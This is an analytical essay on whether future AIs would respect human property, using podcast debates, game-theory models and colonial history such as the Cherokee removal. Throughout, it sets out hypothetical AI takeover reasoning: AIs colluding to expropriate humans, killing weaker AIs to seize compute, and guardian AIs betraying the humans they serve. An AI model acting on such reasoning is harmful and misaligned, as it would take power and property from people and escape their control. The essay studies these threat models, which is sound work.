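Assadi argues that AIs resemble humans because they could later end up in the same position. On the AXRP podcast, he imagined a world with humans at the bottom and three kinds of AI above them, ranked from the weakest (A) through B to the best (C), with work for all three. If the others robbed the humans, the A AIs would become the weakest group left and would see that they could be robbed next.

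Filan didn't think the A AIs had to worry about being robbed too, because the AIs could distinguish those who do useful work from those who do none. The A AIs do useful work, even if less than the others, so robbing them would reduce output, unlike robbing humans.

Assadi's answer was that the A AIs won't always be useful, and that anyone who plans to retire is worse off under a rule that those who don't work shall not eat. Suppose an A AI starts work in 2090, helps rob the humans in 2100, and can no longer find a job in 2110 because newer AIs do everything better. It still has the property it accumulated over twenty years, but it is now in the position the humans were in, and it has helped set a precedent for taking property from those who are no longer useful. The B AIs can expect the same a little later, and so can the C AIs if something better comes along.

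Barnett makes the same argument with pensioners. Well-functioning institutions don't take the wealth of everyone over eighty, even though most people that age are out of work and physically defenceless. If they did, he says, younger people would wonder whether they were next. He thinks AIs might come to see humans as one generation in a long series, each of which grows old.

A critic gave three reasons why the young leave the old alone. They hope to retire themselves, they care about their parents, and they would struggle to organise against the power that older people have built up. The critic thought that only the last could apply to AIs, and that very intelligent AIs would soon overcome that difficulty. Assadi's argument about obsolescence suggests that the first could apply too. But it gives AIs no equivalent of affection for parents, which may be a large part of why the young leave the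 old alone, and Assadi avoids relying heavily on the comparison because humans have special norms about the old. Pensioners also vote in large numbers, but the votes of idle humans would have much less effect among trillions of AIs.

For obsolescence to protect humans, AI progress has to continue. Filan suggested that it might stop one day, when AIs get everything possible out of each atom of matter. Assadi replied that the best way to run a company would still change, and so would fashions. When he was twelve, children wore animal-shaped rubber bracelets called Silly Bandz, but later they might want something else. An AI that was perfect at making one fad product might be useless for making the next. He called this very speculative.

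If AIs knew when progress would end, they would lose a reason to respect older AIs' property long before then. If the AIs of 2200 knew that nothing would ever replace them, they could rob older AIs without fear of being robbed in turn. The AIs of 2190 would foresee this and would gain nothing by setting a good example, since their successors would rob them anyway. The same reasoning would apply to the AIs of 2180, and so on back to the present. The obsolescence argument works best if no generation can tell whether it is the last, and if later AIs treat earlier conduct as a precedent.

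AIs would also need to outlive their usefulness to have a retirement to protect. If engineers could keep upgrading an old AI, it might never need to retire, and only humans would live permanently off their property. Humans might keep up by modifying themselves, as Assadi hoped, but Filan thought they would be harder to upgrade because engineers can design an AI from scratch to be easy to improve, while the human brain didn't evolve that way. If Filan is right, AIs would be more comfortable spending their money on upgrades than on a legal system that protects those who don't work. An AI that expects to be deleted as soon as it falls behind would have no retirement to protect either.

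The last requirement is that AIs care about what they will own later. A paperclip maximiser cares about future paperclips, but it may not care whether it makes them itself. It could leave its savings to a newer AI with the same goal and accept being switched off. It would still want the law to protect that inheritance, but its heir would be a capable worker rather than a helpless old machine. Assadi briefly suggested that AIs might want to retire for its own sake, as some startup founders work hard for ten years and then go sailing. Filan pointed out that anyone building an AI would prefer one that didn't want to stop working, and Assadi agreed not to rest the argument on a desire to retire.

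Some AIs might be confident that they would never become obsolete. Filan supposed that such AIs made up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs made up the other 40%, with no humans working. The strongest AIs would have no reason to fear a precedent for robbing obsolete workers. But if they robbed humans, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages to cover the new risk of being robbed themselves. Assadi thought this could make the robbery not worthwhile.

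Filan suggested that the best AIs could get around the strike by killing the weaker ones as well and running copies of themselves on the captured computers. That makes the conquest more tempting than conquering Alaska, since the winners in Alaska couldn't turn it into more of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs that knew an attack was coming might blow up their own data centre to leave nothing to steal. Filan thought valuable computers would be better protected, and they left the question open.

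Assadi also argued that an economy will always need small, cheap models for simple repetitive jobs, so the best AIs would have to build new ones to replace those they killed. Filan accepted this. But the need for small models gives the best AIs a reason to keep them working, and no strong reason to let them own anything. The best AIs might replace models that build up savings and worry about the law with models that do neither, and the new models would have no interest in striking over what happened to humans.

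### Inherited law and competing firms

Even if AIs would all gain from robbing humans, they would have to agree on a new rule that allowed it and switch to that rule at about the same time. Until they did, each would need the old law for its own contracts. Assadi expects AIs to put their savings and contracts under human law while they work alongside humans. Once human labour is obsolete, he says, they will be "stuck with" the property system that descends from human society. Barnett expects AIs to inherit human culture too, which would make robbing humans as unpopular among them as robbing old people is among humans today.

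Roko Mijic, the commenter who made the case for competing AI firms in the 2025 LessWrong thread, argues that rival firms and governments would hold the inherited law in place. He compares a misaligned AI firm to a cat food company that stops making cat food and stages a military coup, so that it can own all the world's resources and make as much cat food as it likes. Rival companies would win its customers by trying out new flavours, and governments and police, which specialise in preventing coups, would probably defeat it. A misaligned AI firm would likewise face every other AI firm and all the AI-backed governments with an interest in normal property rights. Mijic also argues that a firm can serve its customers well even if the agents inside it care only about their pay, as most human employees to some extent do.

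He would extend this to the AIs that advise and represent individual humans. Even if all of a person's AI guardians hated him, each could watch the others. The first to move against him would risk being reported by another guardian hoping for a reward, and then being deleted. This is safe only if the guardians would find it hard to agree on a joint betrayal and humans can tell true reports from false ones. A critic in the thread thought humans couldn't tell who was right if two much smarter AIs agreed about everything a human could check but disagreed about what would happen in five years. Mijic replied that AIs would build up reputations and that most claims can be checked eventually.

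Mijic grants that AIs could end up with a property system that treats humans like farm animals, but thinks it would be very hard to get there step by step from the present. He instead expects one that includes as many owners as possible, as Bitcoin does, because a wider system attracts more users. This is a good reason to include humans who trade, but a weaker reason to keep those who have stopped trading and only hold land.

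His police stop the cat food company because it breaks the law, but they would also collect a tax that no human could pay if a legislature of AIs lawfully imposed it. The city run by mice in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* also has inherited laws, which its human inhabitants are supposed to uphold.

*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a University of Oxford lecture abstract from February 2024, questions whether AIs would need such laws. It says that people benefit from general rules because they can handle only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. An AI court might decide each dispute on its merits, without a fixed rule of ownership. But AIs with conflicting goals would still disagree about the merits, and an AI planning to build a factory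 over twenty years would want to know beforehand who would own it. AIs with better judgement would therefore still need security against the decisions of others, though they may not need to extend that security to everyone.

Inherited law might also break down without any joint decision by AIs. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of expropriating some property, perhaps because it misjudged its own interest. With a hundred AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%, and with five hundred it is about 92%. Once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but answered that AIs might police one another, since each robbery would undermine the system they all relied on. They would probably be willing to stop a single rogue AI or a greedy firm, but much less willing if most of the enforcers wanted a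 share of what was taken.

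## When can a coalition exclude its weakest members without breaking up?

AIs that enforce the law might let others rob humans if they received a share and stayed safe themselves. Political scientists and economists have modelled similar choices in human societies, such as whether one group defends another or whom to keep in a ruling coalition. These models were not designed with AI in mind, but applying them to AIs and humans helps identify when an AI's fear of being robbed next would protect human property.

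### A ruler who robs one group at a time

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Weingast (1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Rulers obey the law if it is in their interest, and citizens can make it so by resisting together whenever a ruler breaks it. In Weingast's game, a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and can rob both, one or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist. A group that resists loses something whether or not the resistance succeeds, and it succeeds only if both groups resist.

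For a laboratory version of the game, the economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, chose these payoffs for each round:

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler robs nobody and nobody resists | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| The ruler robs A, pays B, and neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| The ruler robs both and neither resists | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
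| Both groups resist | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14 |

When the ruler robs A, A loses 6. The robbery destroys 3 of that, the ruler keeps 2, and B gets 1 for standing aside. A group that resists alone loses 1 by doing so and achieves nothing.

If the parties play only once, B won't help A, because B gets 9 by taking the bribe and 7 by resisting. A knows this and doesn't resist either, since resisting alone would leave it with 1 instead of 2. If the ruler robs both groups, each wants to resist only if it expects the other to.

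Weingast showed that the groups can do better if they play repeatedly. Suppose each group resists every robbery, including a robbery of the other, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever stands aside, the ruler robs both from then on and neither resists. B gets 7 instead of 9 in the round in which it defends A, but if it stood aside, it would get 2 instead of 8 in every later round. Cason and Mui calculate that B will defend A if its discount factor, the value it puts on a point in the next round compared with a point now, is above 1/4. A ruler who expects this robs neither group. The "could be next" argument holds here because B will need A's help later.

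The repeated game has another equilibrium, in which the ruler robs A in every round and shares the spoils with B, and the groups resist only if he robs both. In each round, B gets 9 instead of the 8 it would get under the law, and the ruler gets 8 instead of 6. A can't stop this alone. The equilibrium holds however patient the players are, so patience makes mutual defence possible but doesn't guarantee it. The ruler would earn the same 8 by robbing B and sharing with A, so B is safe only because everyone expects A to be the victim. That expectation is easier to maintain if A is visibly different from B, as humans are from AIs.

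If the strongest AIs are the ruler, weaker AIs are group B and humans are group A, then the weaker AIs have to choose between a bribe and the law. Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which the bribed group did become the next target. In the early 1680s the Tories largely supported the Crown while it drove their Whig rivals out of local office. James II then turned on the Tories too, and politicians from both parties invited William of Orange to invade. Parliament afterwards drew up a Declaration of Rights, which listed things a king may not do and so made it easier for both parties to agree on when to resist. Weingast's *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (2005) returns to the ruler and two citizens and discusses how constitutions often come out of such crises. But the Tories still had strong allies to turn to when they changed their minds,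 while AIs that had helped to rob humans and later regretted it would get little help from the humans.

Cason and Mui tested the game on 378 students and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which players changed partners every round. There, once players had some practice, rulers robbed somebody in 92.5% of rounds. When the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, the rate fell to 67%. It was 88% when a die roll after each round decided whether the three would keep playing together, which isn't significantly lower than with changing partners. Rulers soon learned to rob only one of the two groups. When they tried to rob both early on, the two groups resisted together and succeeded 69% of the time. After the first ten rounds, more than 95% of robberies had a single victim.

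Fear of being next also stopped people from defending the victim. In nine of the eight-round games that settled into robbery, only the bribed group had resisted at the start, and in eight of those nine the ruler made that group the next victim. When Cason and Mui hid from the ruler which group was which, the bribed group resisted 30% of the time instead of 13%. A weaker AI that stood up for humans would take a similar risk if the strongest AIs could see what it did, so the fear that is supposed to protect humans might also stop weaker AIs from defending them.

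Private messages between the two groups reduced robbery substantially, to 44% in the 50-round games and 53% in the games with a random ending. The bribed group's message mattered most. Joint resistance occurred at most 4% of the time unless the bribed group had said it would resist, and 48% to 70% of the time when both groups had said so. Cason and Mui later had a small team make each decision instead of one person and found the same rates of robbery and resistance. The players were students playing for modest sums. Some were probably willing to lose money to punish an unfair ruler, and AIs might not be. Still, the results suggest that an appeal from humans would do much less than a private promise among the weaker AIs.

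All of this depends on the rule that resistance needs both groups, which may not hold for humans and AIs. If the weaker AIs could stop the strongest ones by themselves and human help would add nothing, it wouldn't hurt the weaker AIs if humans later refused to help them. They would need some other reason to defend human property, for example that other AIs would trust them less if they didn't.

*Guarding the Guardians*, an economic model of the rule of law, leads to a similar conclusion. In the model, those in power can credibly promise to respect rights only if they share power more widely than they would later like. Sharing works because it gives more individuals a reason to defend the existing order, and it doesn't matter who those individuals are. Higher returns on investment make rulers more willing to share, which gives some support to the idea that AIs in a fast-growing economy would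 want secure property. But the strongest AIs could find all the defenders they needed among other AIs.

### Which coalitions stop shrinking?

Weingast's game fixes in advance who can stop whom. In *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin let this depend on each party's power, represented by a number. A coalition can take over if it is winning, meaning that it has more than half the total power of everyone still taking part (the paper also allows a higher threshold). It can last if it is self-enforcing, meaning that it contains no smaller coalition that is both winning within it and self-enforcing. A single party is always self-enforcing because it has nobody left to expel.

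Each party wants to be in the final coalition, and wants the other members to have as little combined power as possible. No party can make a binding promise, and an expelled party loses all its power. Under these assumptions, the least powerful coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing takes over. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays.

Two parties of unequal power can never form a lasting coalition, since the stronger has more than half of their combined power and would expel the weaker. Whether a larger coalition would last is less obvious. The examples below apply the paper's rule, with a threshold of one half, to invented numbers.

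| Power of the AIs | Power of humans | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 2 | Everyone stays |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.5 | The AIs expel humans and stay together |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1.5 | Humans and the two weaker AIs expel the strongest AI |

If two AIs have power 4 and 5 and humans have power 2, any two of these parties are together strong enough to expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. For example, if the AIs expelled humans, the AI with 5 would next expel the AI with 4. The AI with 4 therefore wants humans to stay, whether or not it likes them.

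In the second example, the AIs have a combined power of 12 and can keep the peace among themselves without humans. None of them has more than half of the 12, and any two that expelled the third would face the problem of unequal pairs. So the AI with 3 can safely help expel humans. It wouldn't join humans and the AI with 4 against the strongest AI, because that coalition would have a power of 7.5, and the AI with 4 could then expel both its partners. The other coalitions of humans with two AIs fail for the same reason.

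Raising human power to 1.5 changes this. Humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 now have a combined power of 8.5, so the AI with 4 no longer has more than half. Any two of the three could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would again be expelled next, so the coalition is self-enforcing. The three AIs together (12) and humans with the two strongest AIs (10.5) would also be self-enforcing coalitions. The coalition with 8.5 is the least powerful of these, so it forms and expels the strongest AI.

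If three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5, they expel humans whenever human power is below 1. They would also expel humans with a power of 6, who would be the strongest party. Humans are safe when they are strong enough to hold a coalition together but not so strong that the others would do better without them.

If human power is close to zero, the AIs in this model always exclude humans. Removing a party with almost no power doesn't change which of the others can defeat which, so any coalition that would last with humans in it would also last without them. An AI's fear of being excluded next does protect some weak parties, including the AI with 3 in the second example, but only those whose removal would upset the balance among the rest.

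Human power can come from soldiers, control over a power grid, the ability to wreck a chip factory, or AI systems that stay loyal to their human owners. So humans who had lost every job might still have a power of 1.5 in an example like these. But the model treats humans as a single party, and they would be worth less as an ally if they disagreed about which AIs to support.

A shift in power can also leave members open to expulsion after a coalition has formed. Suppose humans and the AIs with power 3 and 4 have expelled the strongest AI, and human power then falls from 1.5 to 0.9. The AI with power 4 is now slightly stronger than its two partners combined, who have 3.9, and can expel them. The AI with power 3 therefore has a selfish reason to stop humans from becoming weaker, at least if it sees the danger early enough.

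Reliable promises would change the outcome in some of these examples but not others. In the first, AIs that could inspect each other's minds and bind themselves to a deal could expel humans and divide everything, because the AI with 4 would no longer have to fear the AI with 5. In the second, the AIs expel humans even if they don't trust each other at all. So the dispute about whether AIs will have superhuman ways to coordinate matters most when humans still help protect weaker AIs from stronger ones, because otherwise self-interest is enough to lead the AIs to expel humans.

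The model probably exaggerates how readily coalitions expel their members. If there were five AIs with powers of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 and no humans, then by the paper's rule the three weakest, with 33 of the total 60, would expel the two strongest. Real groups of near-equals, such as partners in a law firm, seldom do this, partly because they earn money together and a purge would disrupt the business. In the model, members lose nothing by expelling others, and nobody produces anything, trades or goes to court. It describes struggles over power where no law restrains the parties, whereas Assadi and Barnett expect AIs to start out with savings and contracts under a working law. Those would give AIs another reason to leave humans alone, but how strong a reason depends on how much would be lost in an expropriation.

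### Keeping outsiders out of the winning group

Seizing a resource is worth less to a group if the people it excludes can join the group afterwards. Caselli and Coleman (2013), in *On the theory of ethnic conflict*, use this to explain why groups often fight along ethnic lines. In their model, a stronger group can seize something that everybody would otherwise share equally, such as a country's land or minerals, but doing so destroys part of everyone's income. Members of the weaker group can then go to the trouble of passing as members of the stronger one, perhaps by moving away, buying false papers or changing religion. They keep joining until a share of what was seized is no longer worth that trouble.

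In an invented example, a country has 100 people, 60 of them in the stronger group. Each person earns $10,000 a year, and the land brings in another $500,000. In peace, everyone gets $5,000 from the land, for a total of $15,000. If the 60 seize the land and keep the others out, each gets about $8,300 from it and has $16,500 in total, even after the conflict destroys a tenth of all income. But if an outsider can pass as a member of the stronger group for only $6,000, about 23 of the 40 outsiders do so. Each member's share of the land then falls to $6,000, and after the losses from conflict each of the original 60 has $14,400, less than the $15,000 they had in peace. A stronger group that foresaw this would not seize the land.

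A hard-to-fake marker keeps the winning group from growing in this way. Caselli and Coleman expect exploitation to be more likely when skin colour separates two groups than when only language does, since the victims' children can learn the other group's language. They also find that a prize of middling size is the most dangerous. A small prize isn't worth the trouble, and a very large one attracts so many impostors that seizing it is no longer worthwhile. But if nobody can pass as a member of the winning group, a larger prize only makes seizure more tempting.

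Humans can't physically pass for AIs, so they are close to the case where nobody can pass, but their property might be easier to disguise. A man could put his farm in the name of a friendly AI, or of a company with AI shareholders, and keep receiving the rent. The AIs would then have to find out who really benefited from every asset, and some would presumably take a fee to hide the answer. However, the friendly AI could simply keep the farm, and the man would find that hard to prevent once no court heard human claims.

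AIs could also use other markers to keep outsiders from sharing their winnings. Caselli and Coleman note that geography can serve the same purpose as ethnicity, because an army entering an enemy city can be fairly sure which side most people there belong to. AIs in one set of data centres could likewise seize what belonged to those in another. Membership of a model family might be as easy to check as location, for instance with a cryptographic signature. The model explains why a group with a hard-to-fake marker could keep what it took, but many groups of AIs might have such a marker, and the model gives no reason for them to choose humans as the victims.

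In the model, a very large group has a reason to leave a small one alone, because each robber would gain very little. If the stronger group is 99.9% of the population, as eight trillion AIs would be beside eight billion humans, excluding the other 0.1% from an equal division raises each member's share by only about 0.1%. Seizure would then leave the stronger group's members worse off if it destroyed more than 0.1% of income. But this assumes equal shares, and humans might own far more than an equal share when AIs first become much stronger than they are.

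### How much human wealth would make expropriation pay?

A rough break-even sum, which comes from none of these papers, looks at wealth instead of numbers. Let humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and let AIs of equal wealth own the rest. If the AIs take everything and divide it equally, each AI's wealth grows by *h*/(1 − *h*). If the expropriation also costs each AI a fraction *c* of the wealth it had before, it pays when

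*h*/(1 − *h*) > *c*.

If humans own half of everything, expropriating them would increase the AIs' holdings by 100%, so the AIs would profit unless the expropriation cost them as much as they already owned. The gain falls to 11% if humans own 10%, and to 1% if humans own 1%.

The cost *c* is certain, unlike the added risk *p*, and includes fighting, broken contracts and the output lost when other AIs stop investing. The limit on *p* was lower at 50% because the loot was also at risk, but the two limits are nearly the same when the human share is small.

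If AI wealth were doubling every year, pausing that growth for about five days would cost each AI roughly 1% of its wealth, cancelling the gain from taking the last 1% from humans. The AIs would gain even less if taking the property destroyed some of it. If half were destroyed, as in Cason and Mui's game, taking a human share of 10% would be worth a cost of less than 6%.

Nobody knows how large *c* would be, and much of the dispute is about this number. If Assadi is right that AIs would lose confidence in all property, it seems *c* could easily reach several per cent. But if AIs wouldn't see the seizure as theft, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, they might lose little confidence in property, and *c* would be little more than the cost of overcoming human resistance.

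In this calculation humans are safer if they own little, whereas in the coalition examples they were in danger because they had too little power. They would be safest with a small share of wealth and enough power to be useful allies, but wealth is one of the main ways to get power. Humans who gave up most of their property to become a less tempting target might also lose the means to defend the rest.

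This calculation assumes that the AIs act together and share equally, but members of a smaller group could each gain much more. Suppose 1,000 equal AIs own 99% of all wealth and humans own 1%. If ten of the AIs took everything the humans had, each would double its wealth. The other 990 would gain nothing and bear most of the losses from any damage to the economy, so they would have good reason to stop the ten. A bare majority of 501 could instead divide the humans' wealth and gain about 2% each, twice the gain from an equal division among all the AIs. The other 499 would have the same reason to object, but they would be outnumbered.

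## What happened to property when stronger societies conquered weaker ones?

European empires took land and labour from weaker societies while distrusting and often fighting each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, uses this history to argue that rivalry among AIs would not protect humans. He imagines a Native American who sees that laws keep some peace among Europeans and wrongly expects his people to be safe once they have registered as a nation and signed treaties. Kokotajlo thinks AIs might compete fiercely and still leave humans out of any deal they reach, as European powers often did with their native allies. Similarly, in 1814 Andrew Jackson ended a war against one faction of the Creeks by making the Creek nation give up more than 20 million acres, much of it belonging to Creeks who had fought on his side.

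Kokotajlo also mentions the Boxer Rebellion in China. In 1900, eight powers sent troops to suppress it, including Russia and Japan, which were at war with each other less than four years later. The foreign powers made China promise to pay them 450 million taels of silver, about 17,000 tonnes, but left it most of its land. They acted together against a weaker country without settling their own quarrels.

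Assadi replies to such comparisons that the conquerors and the conquered did not share a legal system when they met, that the conquerors rarely took everything, and that some of the worst seizures did not serve the conquerors' interests. Barnett, who also expects AIs to inherit human law, relies on the first point too.

### Mexico and India

In 1521, about 900 Spaniards under Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of native allies. Many allies came from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Tlaxcala kept its own council, its nobles and much of its land, and in 1535 the Spanish Crown promised never to hand the province to a private lord. Some Aztec nobles also benefited. Cortés gave Isabel Moctezuma, the late emperor's daughter, the town of Tacuba and its tribute, and other descendants of the emperor later held Spanish titles. On AXRP, Assadi said the Spaniards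 ennobled the royal family to make the country easier to run, since everybody already agreed who was king.

Ordinary people lost far more. Under the encomienda system, a Spaniard could receive the right to a whole town's tribute and labour. Even Tlaxcala had to send the Crown maize every year. Epidemics killed well over half the native population within a century, and the Crown granted much of the emptied land to Spaniards for ranches and estates. But many villages kept common land, and from the 1590s they could defend it in a special court for native cases.

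Britain also ruled much of India through its existing rulers. When it left in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. Assadi cites the royal house of Hyderabad, which lost its lands only in 1948, after independent India invaded. But the British had already taken a good deal from such states. In 1853 they made Hyderabad hand over Berar, a rich cotton-growing province, to pay for troops under British command. Over the next few years they annexed Jhansi, Nagpur and other states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. The annexations largely stopped after the rebellion of 1857, when many princes stayed loyal and helped the British survive.

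The British, who governed Bengal directly, fixed its land tax in 1793 and auctioned the estates of landlords who fell behind. Many old families lost their land within a generation through these sales rather than military seizure.

The conquests of Mexico and India support Assadi's claim that conquerors rarely take everything. But the conquerors were few in both countries, and they needed the conquered to farm, pay taxes and keep order. Assadi also describes how the Mongols, after conquering northern China, planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and tax them instead. AIs would not have this reason to spare humans who do no work. AIs might still want a few human leaders to keep other humans quiet, and those leaders could keep their estates while everyone else lost theirs.

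### Tasmania

The British settled Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. The settlers wanted pasture for sheep and had convicts to do the work, so they had little use for Aboriginal labour. The government made no treaty and granted the land to colonists as though nobody owned it. Fighting grew worse in the 1820s, and in 1830 more than 2,000 soldiers and civilians marched in a line across the settled districts but captured only two people. George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, then persuaded most of the survivors to leave for Flinders Island. About 200 went, but many soon died there, and by 1847 only 47 remained.

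Assadi calls the British conquest of Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything clearly served the conquerors' interests. He attributes this to the enormous technology gap and the lack of a shared property system. He also says the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate, but Robinson did negotiate with them. In 1846 several of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. It seems the two sides could reach an agreement, but the exiles had no way to make the government honour it. Assadi also describes the Tasmanians as basically extinct, but many people in Tasmania today trace their descent from them, and the state has returned some land since 1995.

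Filan objected on AXRP that the gap between AIs and humans would presumably become that large at some point. Assadi agreed, but thought that humans and AIs would have shared a property system for a very long time by then. So his answer to the Tasmanian comparison depends mostly on the protection shared law can give.

### The Cherokee

The Cherokee tried harder than most weaker peoples to fit into a stronger neighbour's legal order. In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. They took up the kind of farming that American officials urged on them, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one.

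Assadi thinks the Cherokee could have kept a secure place under the policy of Thomas Jefferson, president from 1801 to 1809. He argues that tribes that farmed in the modern way would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and would trade most of the rest for ploughs and training in a "semi-coerced sale". He considers this policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. Even this plan would have taken most of their land, and Jefferson was harsher than Assadi suggests. In a private letter of 1803, Jefferson hoped that government trading posts would draw influential men in the tribes into debts that they could pay only by giving up land. He expected the tribes either to become American citizens in time or to move beyond the Mississippi. In 1802, his government had promised Georgia that it would obtain the tribal land within the state's borders, including land it had guaranteed to the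 Cherokee.

Georgia pressed its claim to Cherokee land harder after prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. It extended its laws over the Cherokee and barred them from testifying against whites. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land away by lottery, and President Jackson did nothing to stop it.

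In 1835 the Supreme Court went further and called the Indian right of occupancy "as sacred as the fee simple of the whites" (quoted in Singer, *Indian Title*). Fee simple is outright ownership. That December, a small faction without authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty that exchanged all the nation's eastern land for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Soldiers rounded up about 16,000 people in 1838, and by the usual estimate some 4,000 died. Several hundred managed to stay in North Carolina.

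Treaties and a victory in court did not save the Cherokee, because the officials who could have enforced them either wanted the land or answered to voters who did. The close vote in Congress suggests that many Americans objected but were outnumbered. Assadi could fairly reply that the Cherokee were never fully inside American law, since they were a separate nation and had no votes in Congress. Humans would start with much better legal standing, but a legislature dominated by AIs could take that standing away, much as Georgia stopped the Cherokee from testifying.

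### When did Americans buy land, and when did they seize it?

Americans acquired most tribal land by treaty and relatively little in battle. Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain in *Raid or Trade?* why treaties later gave way to war. In their model, settlers and a tribe that claim the same land can fight or bargain. Each side has a rough idea of how a war would end, and both do better by agreeing on a price that reflects the likely outcome, because they save the cost of fighting. War becomes more likely if fighting gets cheaper for one side, if the two sides judge their strength differently, or if a bargain is hard to make and enforce.

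According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties between the United States and Native American tribes far outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. The number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War, and in 1871 Congress voted to ratify no more treaties with the tribes.

One explanation is that bargaining became harder as the frontier moved west. Eastern tribes mostly farmed and had clear land rights that other tribes respected, so settlers knew whom to pay. Plains tribes followed the bison, and it was less clear which of them could sell a given piece of land.

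The other explanation is the standing army. Settlers who relied on a militia had to risk their own lives to take land, so they had good reason to bargain. A professional army shifted the cost of fighting to taxpayers and gave officers a career interest in war. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports Anderson and McChesney's argument that such soldiers can gain from fighting even when it makes the population as a whole poorer. This weakens Barnett's argument that AIs would avoid war because it is wasteful. If AIs that command armies gain from a war while others bear the losses, the waste may not deter them.

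The evidence about the army doesn't fit the theory neatly. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* dates it to the end of the Civil War. *European Recessions and Native American Conflict* (Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier, 2022) studied fatal clashes in six western military districts, month by month, from 1869 to 1890, and found that the army's size had no significant effect on whether fighting broke out. It used recessions in Britain to isolate the effect of immigration, since hard times there sent people to America for reasons unrelated to the tribes. Immigration combined with access to railways raised the probability of conflict by about 46%. The United States had a standing army throughout those years, so the study is weak evidence about the earlier change from militias. But it suggests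 that growing demand for land can lead to war even when the balance of force stays much the same.

A stronger party may keep its promises to a weaker one for as long as it has little use for what the weaker one owns. The history of the Sioux fits this pattern. They and their allies fought the US Army successfully in the 1860s, and in 1868 the US government recognised their control of their reservation, partly because new railways had made the disputed trail across it unnecessary. Within a decade, gold had drawn prospectors into the Black Hills, and the government went to war with the Sioux again.

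### How threats and rules lowered the price

Counting treaties as peaceful trade makes the early record look better than it was, since the treaty that removed the Cherokee counts as trade too. The law professor Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, argues that Americans used a whole range of methods between raiding and trading, and chose whichever mix obtained land most cheaply. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than fighting for it. Kades illustrates the bargaining with invented payoffs, in which a peaceful transfer creates a gain of 10 for the two sides to divide:

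| How the sides bargain | United States | Tribe |
|---|---|---|
| Both are tough, and war follows | 2 | 0 |
| Only the United States is tough | 9 | 1 |
| Only the tribe is tough | 3 | 7 |
| Both are conciliatory | 5 | 5 |

War is the worst outcome for the two sides combined. But if the United States can convince the tribe that it will stay tough, the tribe does best to accept 1, since otherwise it gets nothing. Kades describes how bluffs, threats and playing tribes off against each other moved the result towards 9 for the United States and 1 for the tribe. Disease had the same effect, as did settlers who drove away the animals that tribes hunted, which made nearby land less valuable to the tribes. AIs could put similar pressure on human owners, for instance by building so much machinery around a town that its people wanted to sell.

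*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models such pressure. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the tribe chooses how hard to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and war follows if the tribe refuses it. Settlers use violence beforehand to pay less. They are more likely to buy than to fight if the tribe depends on their economy, because the tribe then values what they offer. Outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the price. Humans would depend heavily on goods made by AIs, so AIs would be more likely to buy human property at a low price than to go to war for it, and humans would do better if some AIs helped them resist. The model is theoretical, but *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a similar idea on treaties and concluded that the government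 used its military strength to pay less for land.

Rival buyers would normally bid the price up. Kades imagines two Americans who each want to buy tribal land and resell it for $3 an acre. If neither bids against the other, each pays two cents for an acre and makes $2.98. If they compete, the price rises to a dollar an acre and each makes $2. But a buyer who is alone in bidding higher gets both acres and makes $4, so each is tempted to outbid the other, and they need someone to stop them from competing.

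Governments limited who could buy land from the tribes in two ways. European powers recognised that whichever of them "discovered" a region had the sole right to acquire land there, though they broke this rule when it suited them. Within each region, the government usually barred its own subjects from buying directly from the tribes. The US Supreme Court confirmed the American version of this rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* in 1823, when it refused to recognise titles that private companies had bought from two tribes. Kades reports that tribes typically received about two cents an acre or less, while the government's minimum price to settlers was two dollars an acre. In 1793 a group of tribes protested that they had never agreed to sell to only one buyer, and that any deal between the British king and the Americans was "an affair which concerns you and him, and not us".

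This may be Kokotajlo's best evidence, although he doesn't mention it. The European powers needed only a simple rule about who could buy land where, and courts that ignored any other sale. They didn't have to trust each other much or read each other's minds. AIs could adopt a similar rule for human land while still calling humans the owners. No AI would have to rob anyone, and if the rule applied only to sales by humans, AI owners would have little reason to fear for their own titles.

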